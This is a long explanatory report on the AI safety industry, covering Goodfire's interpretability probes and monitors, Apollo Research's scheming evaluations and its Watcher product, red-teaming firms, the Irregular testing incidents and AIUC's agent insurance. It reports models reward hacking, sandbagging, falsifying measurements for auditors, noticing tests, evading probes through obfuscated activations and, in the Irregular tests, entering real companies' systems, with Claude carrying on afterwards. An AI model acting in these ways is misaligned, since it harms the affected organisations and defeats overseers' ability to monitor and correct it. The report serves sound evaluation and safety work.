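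In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went much further, claiming that the mixing was mostly a misreading of early evidence. He estimated from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main function. If he is right, a company could often read neurons directly and skip the autoencoder. Several OpenAI employees called the result historic, but interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, judged it an important update that some people had badly oversold, and pointed out that the earlier figure of 1.7% interpretable neurons was not directly comparable with the 90%.

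### Probes as monitors

A probe is a much cruder tool than an autoencoder, and so far it has been the more useful one to sell. It needs labelled examples, so it finds only what its makers have decided to look for. In its usual form it is one line of arithmetic:

p = σ(w·x + b)

The probe multiplies each activation in x by its weight in the list w, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to convert the total to a probability between 0 and 1. One simple way to get w is to take the average activations on examples that have the property and subtract the average activations on examples that lack it.

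In an example borrowed from Astral Codex Ten, a network has three neurons, and its activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) on texts about cats and zero on other texts. These three numbers become w. A new text that produces (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.56 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.70, and one that produces (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08. A threshold of about 0.4 separates the two. Real models have thousands of neurons in each layer, but the calculation is the same.

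Probes cost little to run because the model has already computed its activations while answering. The alternative is to pay to run a second large model on the first one's output. Latent Space describes how Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, uses Goodfire's methods to detect personal data word by word, so that private information does not reach outside suppliers. The engineers could not train on real customers' data, so they trained the probe on invented examples and relied on it to transfer to real ones, in both English and Japanese. Rakuten would presumably want this ordinary privacy product even if nobody worried about AI escaping human control.

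Goodfire's work on reward hacking is closer to the original concerns of AI safety. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training or testing by a shortcut, such as finding the answer key, instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) tested three strong open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. But its definition is broad. It includes copying a solution from memory after being told to work it out, and reasoning about hidden tests, both much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face.

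The researchers used the subtraction method described above on simple invented coding examples to find an internal signal. They then searched internet text for the passages that produced the strongest signal. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast during a speed test but not in normal use. Another described a program that converted aerial photographs into maps and hid information in its output to use later. Neither passage is a coding exercise, so the signal seems to track something like gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the invented examples. Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cases that a second model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning.

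### What false alarms cost a buyer

In October 2026 Goodfire released a monitor for users of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. The monitor reportedly caught 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 8.7% of safe ones. Checking 1,500 sessions reportedly cost $51, compared with $233 for a model that reads every step.

How good those error rates are depends mostly on how common bad sessions are. Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is bad, and that a business runs 10,000 sessions:

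| | Bad sessions | Safe sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 9,990 |
| Flagged | about 9 | about 870 |
| Not flagged | about 1 | about 9,120 |

About one alarm in 93 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the business pays for about 73 hours of work to find nine bad sessions. If the monitor stops every flagged session automatically, it interrupts about one safe session in eleven, and most customers would turn off automatic stopping within a day.

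The monitor can still be worth buying as a first filter. At the reported prices, screening 10,000 sessions costs about $340, and sending the roughly 880 flagged sessions to the more expensive model would add about $137. The total is roughly $477, compared with about $1,550 for having the more expensive model read all 10,000. The buyer saves more than two thirds of the money, but the filter misses 6% of bad sessions. The second model will raise some false alarms of its own, but it reads far fewer sessions. Raising the monitor's threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more bad sessions.

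At this rate of bad sessions, half of the alarms would be real only if the monitor flagged fewer than 0.1% of safe sessions, less than a ninetieth of the share it reportedly flags. A seller who quotes only the 94% leaves out the false alarm rate, which matters most to a business whose agents' sessions are mostly safe.

The same calculation gives a much better result for developers who are training a model. If half of all training attempts involve reward hacking, which is the low end of Goodfire's range, a detector with these error rates would flag 4,700 bad attempts and 435 good ones out of every 10,000, so about 92% of its alarms would be right. An imperfect probe may therefore be worth far more to a customer who trains models than to one who only runs them.

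### Using internal signals in training

By February 2026 Goodfire was selling what it called a "model design environment". Goodfire says customers use the platform with its staff to study models and data, improve a model's behaviour and monitor it in production. The largest change from Ember was that the company had begun to intervene in training.

Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, explains why in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which the company published the same month. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data or rewards, and train again, hoping their tests catch everything they care about. McGrath wants to see what each example is teaching the model and choose which parts it keeps. He calls this intentional design.

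McGrath gives the example of a model that practises arithmetic on texts written in pirate slang and so learns both. Training changes a model by computing a gradient, a list of the small changes that would make it better at the current example. For each autoencoder feature, Goodfire's researchers measure how closely the gradient lines up with the feature's direction, multiply that by the feature's strength and average over the text. This gives a rough table of what the example would teach, including arithmetic, pirate slang and side effects such as starting more sentences with "So". A customer could then ask in plain English for the arithmetic without the slang. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, McGrath writes, because the model finds another way to learn the slang. He says that other algorithms do work, but that current techniques mostly shape fairly simple behaviours.

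The best documented result concerns hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Goodfire told investors that it had used interpretability to halve them in one model. *Features as Rewards*, by Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), all at Goodfire, describes the design. They tested Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small open model from Google, on LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, biology and history that call for long answers.

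The researchers first had a stronger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, pick out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and use web search to label each as supported or hallucinated. They used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One locates claims in the text, and the other estimates the chance that a claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma to either keep it or write a retraction or correction. Another pair of probes, also trained on Gemini's judgements, scores the result. Training rewarded Gemma for high scores, as long as its text was readable and on topic.

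Using probes as the judge made the training affordable. Prasad and colleagues estimate that paying Gemini to judge the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000. The probes cost about $3,800. They also judged better than Gemma itself: from 256 possible corrections for each error, the ones the probes picked succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than the ones Gemma picked by scoring its own work in writing.

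The headline figure was 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma, but only with the whole apparatus running:

| What runs when the model answers | Cut in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Retrained Gemma alone | 10% |
| Retrained Gemma with the monitor, corrections kept out of the running answer | 31% |
| Original Gemma with the monitor, corrections written into the running answer | about the same as the row above |
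| Retrained Gemma with the monitor, corrections written in, best of 32 attempts at each | 58% |

The retrained model alone would give a customer a 10% improvement. Running the monitor on the original model and letting it correct itself as it went achieved more than half of the 58% without retraining. Most of the gain came from what Gemma wrote after its own corrections, which made the rest of the answer more careful. This included making fewer checkable claims, about 59 in answers with corrections compared with about 64 before.

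In the full set-up, the monitor caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false. The system fixed 22% of the errors it caught, retracted 36%, and mishandled the rest, so it dealt properly with about 32 of every 100 false claims.

Prasad and colleagues checked several ways this result could mislead. The retrained model on its own made as many claims as before, so it was not just saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the retrained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard tests barely moved, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In rare cases, repeated corrections turned an answer into nonsense.

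The evaluation's weak point is that Gemini supplied the labels for training the probes and also graded the final result, using the same prompts and tools. The system may therefore have learned some of Gemini's mistakes and been marked correct for them. The researchers audited samples by hand, which helps, but everyone who checked worked for Goodfire, whose product was being tested. An outside group could repeat the experiment without Goodfire's permission, because Gemma is open and LongFact++ comes from Obeso and colleagues, who have no stake in the outcome.

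Goodfire has since applied the training method to cheating. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* on a paper the company released on 5 November 2026. Its researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. The researchers then used a probe to penalise the signal for cheating, and Goodfire says this sharply reduced the cheating. Early tests also suggest that the technique can make models less likely to flatter users and medical image models less likely to rely on misleading clues.

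### Does training on a detector spoil it?

Many safety researchers think it is unwise to train a model against the tools used to inspect it. If developers train a model until a lie detector stops going off, the model may have stopped lying, or it may have learned to represent lies in a form the detector misses. The detector gives the same reading in both cases, so the developers can no longer rely on it and may not realize this.

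This matters more as other ways of monitoring models become less reliable. Researchers have relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Booth reports that models can be selective about what they write when there are signs they are being watched, and can increasingly do the work without writing it down. Internal signals would be the natural replacement, so making them unreliable now would do more harm.

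Prasad and colleagues themselves cite evidence that supports the critics, a 2024 paper by Bailey and colleagues on "obfuscated activations" that showed ways around defences that depend on a model's internals. McGrath accepts that the naive method, training directly through a probe, fails. The gradient specifies exactly how to shift the model's internal representation so that the probe reads low, which is much easier than changing the behaviour. His pirate example, in which the model learns the slang by another route, illustrates the same problem.

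He replies that developers can use a probe in training without giving the model that option. In the hallucination work, the model being trained writes some text. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the text, and the probe reads the copy's activations. The trained model can raise its reward only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own internals, because the probe doesn't look at them during training. Goodfire calls the general principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient.

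So far the results favour him. McGrath reports that the method held up through billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. Prasad and colleagues found that the probe chose corrections as well when reading the trained model as when reading the original. But they say that in this case it was easier for the model to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probe, and that further training might change that.

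One reason to be careful about extending the result is model size. Booth says the models in the November paper are roughly one three-hundredth the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel, a co-author, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes work better. That is reasonable, but larger models are also better at finding shortcuts. Running the probes on a frozen copy of the model blocks one shortcut, but the model can still learn to write text that the probes misclassify.

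The second reason seems more serious. People can check for hallucinations and opened answer files without a probe, by searching the web or reading a log, so the researchers would have found out if training had broken the probe. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and the detector might be the only evidence. Success at reducing hallucinations is therefore only limited reassurance that the same method would work against deception.

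Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire, has proposed using interpretability as a test set, meaning that developers would keep it out of training and use it only to examine the finished model. McGrath suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as autoencoders, because they have to run on every example. Testing happens once before release, so developers could use slower and more powerful tools, including AI agents that investigate the model at length.

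How much this helps depends on whether the two sets of tools fail in different ways. If each misses a tenth of bad cases and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one case in a hundred, but if they fail for the same reason, both will miss one in ten and the second set adds nothing. McGrath concedes that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models store concepts, which limits how different they can be. He also calls every solution to this problem, including his own, hypothetical for now, and says that any of them would need extensive testing, as Amodei's proposal has already had, before being used in training a frontier model.

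McGrath argues that ruling the technique out now would close off options before anyone has explored them, and that seems right for research on small open models. Using it on a frontier model is riskier, because the whole field could lose a method of inspection if something went wrong. Goodfire also has a commercial interest that its critics lack. It sells the training method and the monitors, and its staff analyse models during training under the four-way arrangement with OpenAI.

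### Reading models of biology

The second part of Goodfire's business is scientific discovery, which has little to do with misbehaviour. Some neural networks can predict things about biology or chemistry that scientists cannot explain, and Goodfire offers to find out what the networks are using. McGrath had done similar work at DeepMind, where he and his co-authors extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

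The main result came from studying a model built by the company Prima Mente. The model was trained on epigenetic data, which records the chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. Goodfire's researchers studied how the model detected Alzheimer's disease and identified what they describe as a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs of the disease. They announced the result in January 2026, and Goodfire calls it the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from examining the inner workings of a large pretrained model.

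The claim rests on Goodfire's own account, and the company's announcement cites no outside test, which a biomarker needs. A model that has learned from one group of patients may have picked up on something particular to that group, such as how a clinic stored its samples. Interpretability can show what the model relies on without showing that it is a sign of the disease. Researchers would have to measure the marker in new patients from other clinics, without knowing who was ill, and see whether it still separated people with the disease from those without it. Goodfire lists removing such misleading factors among the aims of its scientific work.

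Goodfire's funding announcement lists aims but no results for its work with the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, and the Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group. The aims are to discover new science, improve models and make sure that findings are clinically useful. The partnerships still have commercial value, since a hospital system is a demanding customer, but they don't yet show whether the method works in medicine. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire had recovered the periodic table from chemistry models trained on raw data. This is a better sign, although a small one, because anyone can compare the result with the known table.

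This work could be very important to Goodfire's finances. A drug company may pay for a new biomarker whatever it thinks about AI safety, and McGrath calls scientific discovery a core part of the mission. Some of the money and staff counted under AI safety are therefore going to medicine.

### Silico, its price and its competitors

By September 2026 Goodfire's main product was Silico, an AI agent that does interpretability research, with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, a customer gives Silico a research goal, and it plans experiments, runs them across many computers and returns results the customer can inspect. It can use probes and autoencoders, test what causes a behaviour, and trace behaviour back to the training data. The engineering behind this is a large part of what customers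 pay for. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how its engineers modified the software that serves Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, to collect its activations in a single overnight run.

The Cognitive Revolution gives Silico's price as $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year. An investor hoping for a tenfold return might need Goodfire to reach $625 million in annual sales, which would take about 52,000 subscriptions at that price. There may not be that many teams that train or modify their own models and want to look inside them, so Goodfire will probably also need large contracts with a few developers, hospitals or drug companies. It has been preparing for such customers, and in May 2026 it announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, an outside audit of security practices that big companies often ask of their suppliers.

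McGrath writes that Goodfire is not trying to build superintelligence through AI that improves itself, a possibility that worries many people in AI safety. Silico is slightly in tension with that statement, because an agent that runs experiments on a model and suggests how to train it better does some of an AI researcher's work.

The other interpretability startups are much smaller. Guide Labs builds language models whose internal concepts are meant to be readable from the start, which avoids having to decode a finished network. But customers have to adopt a Guide Labs model, and that model has to compete with ordinary ones on quality. Tilde studies trained networks, as Goodfire does, but puts more weight on using what it learns to build better ones.

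Goodfire's strongest competitors are probably the frontier developers. Booth reports that Anthropic already uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user, and the company has its own interpretability researchers. The developers also control access to their models' activations, which probes need. A business that uses GPT or Claude over the internet receives only the text, so it cannot buy a Goodfire monitor for that model. Unless a developer gives Goodfire access, Goodfire's customers have to be organisations that run open models or train their own, which is one reason a partnership with a company like Baseten makes sense.

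## What do evaluation and agent-monitoring companies sell?

Evaluation companies need less access to a model than Goodfire does. Goodfire's probes read a model's activations, but evaluators can test a model's behavior by sending it tasks over the internet and reading its answers. Outsiders can therefore test closed models such as GPT and Claude. Agent-monitoring companies need only a record of what an agent did, which the business running the agent already has. Testing a model before its release is harder to arrange, because the developer has to give the testers access.

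### How a paid evaluation works

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the terms on which the company buys outside tests and includes excerpts from its contracts. The two sides first agree on the scope of the work, which is sometimes only a review of OpenAI's own methods. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI's staff estimated the worst that a malicious user could do. Outside assessors reviewed the procedure because few groups outside the large developers could have repeated the experiments. Apollo has more freedom in its assignments. It agrees with OpenAI on an area of risk, such as scheming, then uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion.

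Apollo and the developer also have to agree on exactly what Apollo is testing. Apollo Research told NIST, the US standards agency, that any evaluation needs this, along with enough access and staff. A developer saves many versions of a model during training (checkpoints), and customers use the last one together with tools, instructions and filters, so a result for one version may not hold for another. Apollo's *Scheming research*, which lists the company's pre-release evaluations, usually identifies the version. In May 2025 Apollo found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied before, but Anthropic could still change the model before selling it.

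Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement before they get access. By default OpenAI offers only models and information that it intends to make public, but it grants more when testers need it to answer a question. People testing for dangerous abilities may get a version with fewer safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Those looking for scheming may get the raw chain of thought, which can show that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging). OpenAI can also agree not to keep a copy of the testers' data.

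To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. Its staff used the models remotely.

To look for scheming, Apollo Research gives a model a job, some tools and a reason to be dishonest. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a model that sent auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately did badly on tests to keep its abilities. Apollo used 26 evaluations on GPT-5, compared with 14 tasks for GPT-4o a year earlier. The goal Apollo wrote into GPT-5's instructions strongly influenced how deceptively it behaved, so a deception rate partly reflects the test. This is why Apollo often compares a model's results with those of earlier models.

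According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company usually has 48 to 72 hours to test a new model, and typically runs at least thousands of simulations on it and at least one other model for comparison. It needs so many because the worst behaviour may be rare. If a model sabotages one task in 1,000, the chance that a tester sees no sabotage in n tasks is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 tasks and 5% for 3,000. People cannot read thousands of long transcripts in three days, so software has to do much of the scoring.

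Both the developer and the tester can keep results from the public. The contract excerpts classify the testers' work, the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's terms as confidential. Testers may publish for non-commercial research, but OpenAI must first approve the text in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR disclosed at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Apollo Research may also withhold findings on its own, under a policy of sharing each project only as widely as its risks allow. Most of its results appear as a summary in the developer's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, and it sometimes publishes a longer version itself.

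OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the result. Some assessors turn the payment down. Testers can also decline to give a verdict. In February 2026, Apollo refused to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### One result and two ways to read it

Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage before OpenAI released it on 9 July 2026. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. OpenAI published the evaluation in the sandbagging section of its system card.

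Apollo also counted how often the model mentioned that it seemed to be taking an alignment test. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because of it, so a fall looks like good news. But the figure combines two things:

share of samples that mention the test = share in which the model notices it × share of those in which it says so

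GPT-5.5 said it was being tested in 43% of samples, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16%. Suppose GPT-5.5 said so half the time it noticed, which means it noticed in 86% of samples. If GPT-5.6 Sol was equally likely to say so when it noticed, it noticed in only 32%, and Apollo's tests have become more convincing. But if it still noticed in 86%, it said so only 19% of the time it noticed, and the model has become less likely to mention the test. The 16% figure alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that OpenAI's system card gives the same warning.

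In May 2026 Apollo also recorded its highest rate of test awareness up to that point, in Meta's Muse Spark. After testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour did "not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer. A developer that pays for a scheming test may therefore get a clean result that the tester considers nearly uninformative. Apollo deserves credit for saying so in a customer's launch documents, though this limitation makes its tests awkward to sell.

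### Apollo becomes a company

On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives donations and handles legal duties for projects without their own charity, to become a public benefit corporation. The main reason it gave was that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to serve at scale as a nonprofit. It also argued that safety tools lagged so far behind what AI systems required that catching up would take a much larger organisation. It expected safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

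The argument about scale has some support. Apollo Research appealed for funding in its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (December 2024). Thirteen months later, investors led by the venture firm 50Y offered Apollo more money than it wanted to take.

Demand is harder to judge, because Apollo's announcement included no figures for orders or revenue. Apollo lists ten pre-release evaluations in the 17 months to December 2025 and six in the first seven months of 2026. The pace increased, but developers were also releasing models more often. Of the first ten evaluations, eight were for OpenAI and two for Anthropic. That is a very small market, and the investors were presumably betting on the products that Apollo planned to build for other customers.

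The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property and separated its product team from its research, which donors still partly fund. Apollo says it had always told its foundation funders that it might become a company.

The independent "mission directors" on Apollo's board may put the company's purpose first, but they need other directors' votes to get a majority. On the present board of three, Daniel Kokotajlo, the first mission director, has the deciding vote only when the other two disagree. On a board of six, two mission directors would need two more votes. Apollo's announcement mentions no veto, though the company says it is working on further safeguards. The seats are useful because they guarantee that someone on the board will argue for the mission, but a determined majority could still overrule the mission directors.

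By May 2026 evaluations had become Apollo Research's second research priority. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. Apollo's researchers now mainly study whether and how scheming will arise in future systems, for example whether longer reinforcement learning makes models more deceptive. This is a little surprising, because four months earlier Apollo had cited demand for its evaluations as a reason to become a company. It suggests that customers' orders were not yet setting the research agenda.

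### Watcher and the market for monitors

Apollo Research's first product is Watcher, which monitors coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to the company's *Watcher*, the software records what agents do, grades it with language models, can step in while an agent is working, and shows a team the results on a dashboard. In its February announcement, *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), the company said Watcher looked for more than twenty kinds of failure, including ignored instructions, deception and dangerous code.

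Apollo's Watcher has two versions. Watcher Live follows an agent as it works and blocks an unwanted action or steers the agent back to its task. Watcher Analyze goes through the records of all an organisation's agents, so that a security team can find recurring failures or work out why one agent went wrong. Apollo compares the product to the software companies use to manage employees' laptops and detect intrusions on them. Its first partner was Tailscale, a networking company whose gateway collects an organisation's agent logs in one place for Watcher to read.

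Apollo later made Watcher free for anyone to install. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* lists actions the product stops, such as leaking a secret, deleting infrastructure or pushing code to a public repository. Watcher allows routine work such as reading files and running harmless tests. The free version sends sessions to Apollo's cloud for grading, and teams that want to host Watcher themselves have to contact the company. Apollo presumably expects its revenue to come from those teams.

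Apollo says it based the default settings on research into tens of thousands of real agent sessions and more than 40 kinds of failure. The launch post includes neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. A buyer would want both, because Apollo says a coding agent takes hundreds of actions a minute. At 200 actions a minute, a monitor that wrongly stopped one safe action in 1,000 would interrupt the developer every five minutes. Developers who bypass security rules will not tolerate many false alarms, and in a survey by the security company Snyk that Apollo cites, 80% of developers admitted bypassing their employer's rules for AI code.

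Agent developers also compete with monitoring companies. Anthropic's auto mode decides whether Claude Code's next action may go ahead, and OpenAI has an automatic reviewer for Codex. Apollo tested both in pilot projects in 2026 and is working with OpenAI to fix the weaknesses it found, so it is helping to improve products that do much the same job as its own. Apollo's advantage is that its product, Watcher, covers agents from more than one developer, which matters to a company whose engineers use several.

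White Circle sells a broader monitor, which checks requests and answers against rules each customer writes. A bank might worry about mishandled customer data, and a shop about a chatbot that promises refunds it cannot issue. According to Nolan, its customers include Lovable, which lets people build software by describing it, and several unnamed financial and legal firms.

White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, argues that developers have weak reasons to build such controls themselves, partly because they charge for the text a model processes even when it refuses a request. This seems a minor consideration, since the income from refused requests must be small compared with the cost of a scandal. His stronger argument is that a developer tunes its models for all its customers at once and cannot know what each bank or shop forbids.

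### Companies that try to break models

Irregular's main product is a set of simulated cyberattacks. The company gives a model an objective inside an invented company's network and measures how far the model gets without human help. In one test, the model plays an assistant to a malicious employee who wants confidential data. The tests are meant to warn developers, before release, that criminals could use the model in the same way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all used them. Developers care about the results because OpenAI and others base their safeguards on how dangerous a model's cyber abilities are.

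Alice tests for a wider range of misbehaviour on behalf of Anthropic, Google and Cohere. Its researchers try malicious prompts and agent tasks on a model, looking for behaviour the developer did not intend. After release, the businesses that use the model add their own rules to the developer's safeguards and run simulated attacks to test them. Dina reports that Alice's chief executive would not tell Bloomberg which models the company had tested, citing confidentiality. Outsiders therefore can't compare Alice's findings with how those models later behaved.

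Gray Swan also sells to frontier developers and ordinary businesses. Haize Labs, a New York startup, sells automated red-teaming. Working for frontier developers probably helps these companies' reputations more than their revenue, because there are few such developers and many businesses.

### When tests reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, four of Irregular's customers found that models had got into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests. These cases were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

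Anthropic's account was the first to become public, on 30 July. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had reached the systems of three organisations. The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access. OpenAI's account followed within a week. Willison (2026), a software developer and widely read blogger, quotes its explanation that the invented target in one test happened to share its name with a real website.

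Meta also disclosed an incident in early August and was more direct about the cause. In a CNN report quoted by Willison, a spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", which had let a model onto the internet. The Next Web (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and says it made unauthorised changes to another company's internal infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident after The Information reported it.

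Google was the last to confirm, on 18 September, although its tests had taken place in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that Gemini had entered three websites believing they were part of the test. Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real, that it did no damage, and that the incident was not misalignment.

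| Developer | Made public | What the developer said went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Claude had internet access, although its instructions said otherwise |
| OpenAI | Early August | Misconfigured test environment; an invented target's name matched a real site |
| Meta | Early August | Misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini mistook three real companies for permitted targets |

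According to Irregular's report, which the company held back until its customers had commented, models targeted a real website in a handful of test runs, usually hundreds of steps in. The report attributes this to human error. Staff had chosen a fictional company name without noticing that it matched a real domain, and internet access was on when it should not have been. Irregular told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that this was neither a "sandbox escape" nor a sophisticated action by the models. It argues that all the disclosures concern the same underlying issue from a single test scenario and were not materially separate incidents.

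Constantin accepts most of this. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the cause was one badly configured test, not four developers losing control of four models, so the story is about managing a supplier rather than what AI can do. The configuration explains how the models got out, but not why they behaved differently afterwards. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Claude, unlike Gemini, carried on after realising that it had reached real companies. Irregular's claim that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour is therefore hard to accept.

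The claim about a single scenario is also doubtful, because Anthropic said that each of its three incidents involved a different one. Irregular may mean only the incident that its report concentrates on, but a reader could easily take it to mean all of them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that Irregular never gave a total number of incidents, and quoted Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found "a lot of marketing spin" in the report. Google said it didn't announce its case sooner because its safety checks had worked as intended. That reason is no more convincing, since Gemini stopped only when it was already inside.

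Irregular says it switched off the faulty test, went through the logs and made sure the affected organisations knew. It is also adding more layers of detection, having people review more of what models do, and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to write down each test's set-up with the customer, because OpenAI attributed its case partly to a misunderstanding between the two companies. It will check invented names again before each run, because someone may register a matching domain after the test is written. Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the testing procedures but did not specify them.

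Detecting these incidents will remain difficult. Irregular puts them at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and ordinary runs are also full of attacks, because attacking is the task. If software wrongly flagged just 1% of ordinary runs, reviewers would face about 100 false alarms for each real incident. Preventing the incidents looks easier. Internet standards reserve certain web address endings, such as ".test", that nobody can register, so a fictional company's address with such an ending could never belong to a real company. But a model would probably recognise the address as a sign that it was in a test.

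Cutting off internet access completely would be safer still, but Irregular argues that some tests need it, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it would underestimate the danger. Irregular has promised a paper on common rules for internet access during testing. Until developers and testers agree on such rules, customers have to rely on each testing company's own precautions. In this case, those precautions failed at a company that four of the largest developers had chosen.

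### Turning a standard into an insurance premium

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells certificates and insurance for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that Rune Kvist, Brandon Wang and Rajiv Dattani founded the company, that it launched publicly in July 2025, and that its investors include Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Kvist argues that the managers who decide whether a large company may use an agent lack the data to make that yes-or-no choice. A third party that sees many companies' agents can judge the risk better than any one company's security chief.

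The process starts with a standard called AIUC-1. InsurTech Analyst's *InsurTech startup AIUC launches with $15m seed funding* says it draws on the EU's AI Act, NIST's guidance on AI risk and MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. TBPN Digest (2026) says the standard has 50 requirements and that AIUC scores companies against them with technical tests and red-teaming. For instance, AIUC could test a requirement that an agent must not reveal one customer's data to another by trying a few thousand times to make it do so and counting how often it does. According to Zeltser, outside auditors accredited by AIUC collect the evidence and write the reports, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

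The test results then affect the price. Reinsurance News quotes AIUC as saying that the cost and availability of cover depend directly on the audit, and that safer systems get better terms. With invented numbers, suppose an insurer expects a 2% chance of a claim in a year and an average payout of $500,000. Its expected loss is $10,000. If 35% of the premium goes on commission, costs and profit, the premium must be

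$10,000 ÷ 0.65 ≈ $15,400.

If an audit halves the estimated chance of a claim, it would cut the annual cost of insuring an agent by half, to about $7,700. The agent's maker therefore has a reason to spend up to $7,700 a year on passing the audit, whatever it thinks about AI safety.

The 2% estimate is the weak point. Car insurers have data on millions of accidents, but AIUC announced what it called the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent only in February 2026, for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. For now the estimate has to come mostly from the tests, and nobody knows how well failures under deliberate attack predict claims in ordinary use. Agents also change, so a certificate for last year's version may mean little, and Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions an audit covered.

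Zeltser also describes a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, awards the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. He compares this to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that, unlike a rating agency, AIUC would lose money if the agents it certified failed.

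That reply depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, writes in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC is reportedly not a licensed insurer. It prices the risk and keeps a commission, while a licensed partner issues the policy and is liable for the claims. Mindgard mentions the insurer Beazley as one such partner. If this is right, the partner would bear the losses from a surge in claims first, and AIUC would suffer later, when the partner cut its commission or stopped working with it. AIUC would still have an incentive to be careful, since it can't sell insurance without a partner, but that incentive would be weaker and less immediate than the founders suggest.

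The founders discussed their plans in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, but so far they insure more modest risks. The ElevenLabs policy covers leaked data, unauthorised advice and false statements that cause financial loss. Insurance works well for losses of this size because the policyholder would otherwise have to pay them. It works much less well for disasters because policies have a maximum payout. If the maximum is $10 million, the insurer pays the same whether an agent causes $10 million of damage or $10 billion, so the premium gives nobody a reason to prevent damage above $10 million.

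## Did the spread of AI agents create the demand?

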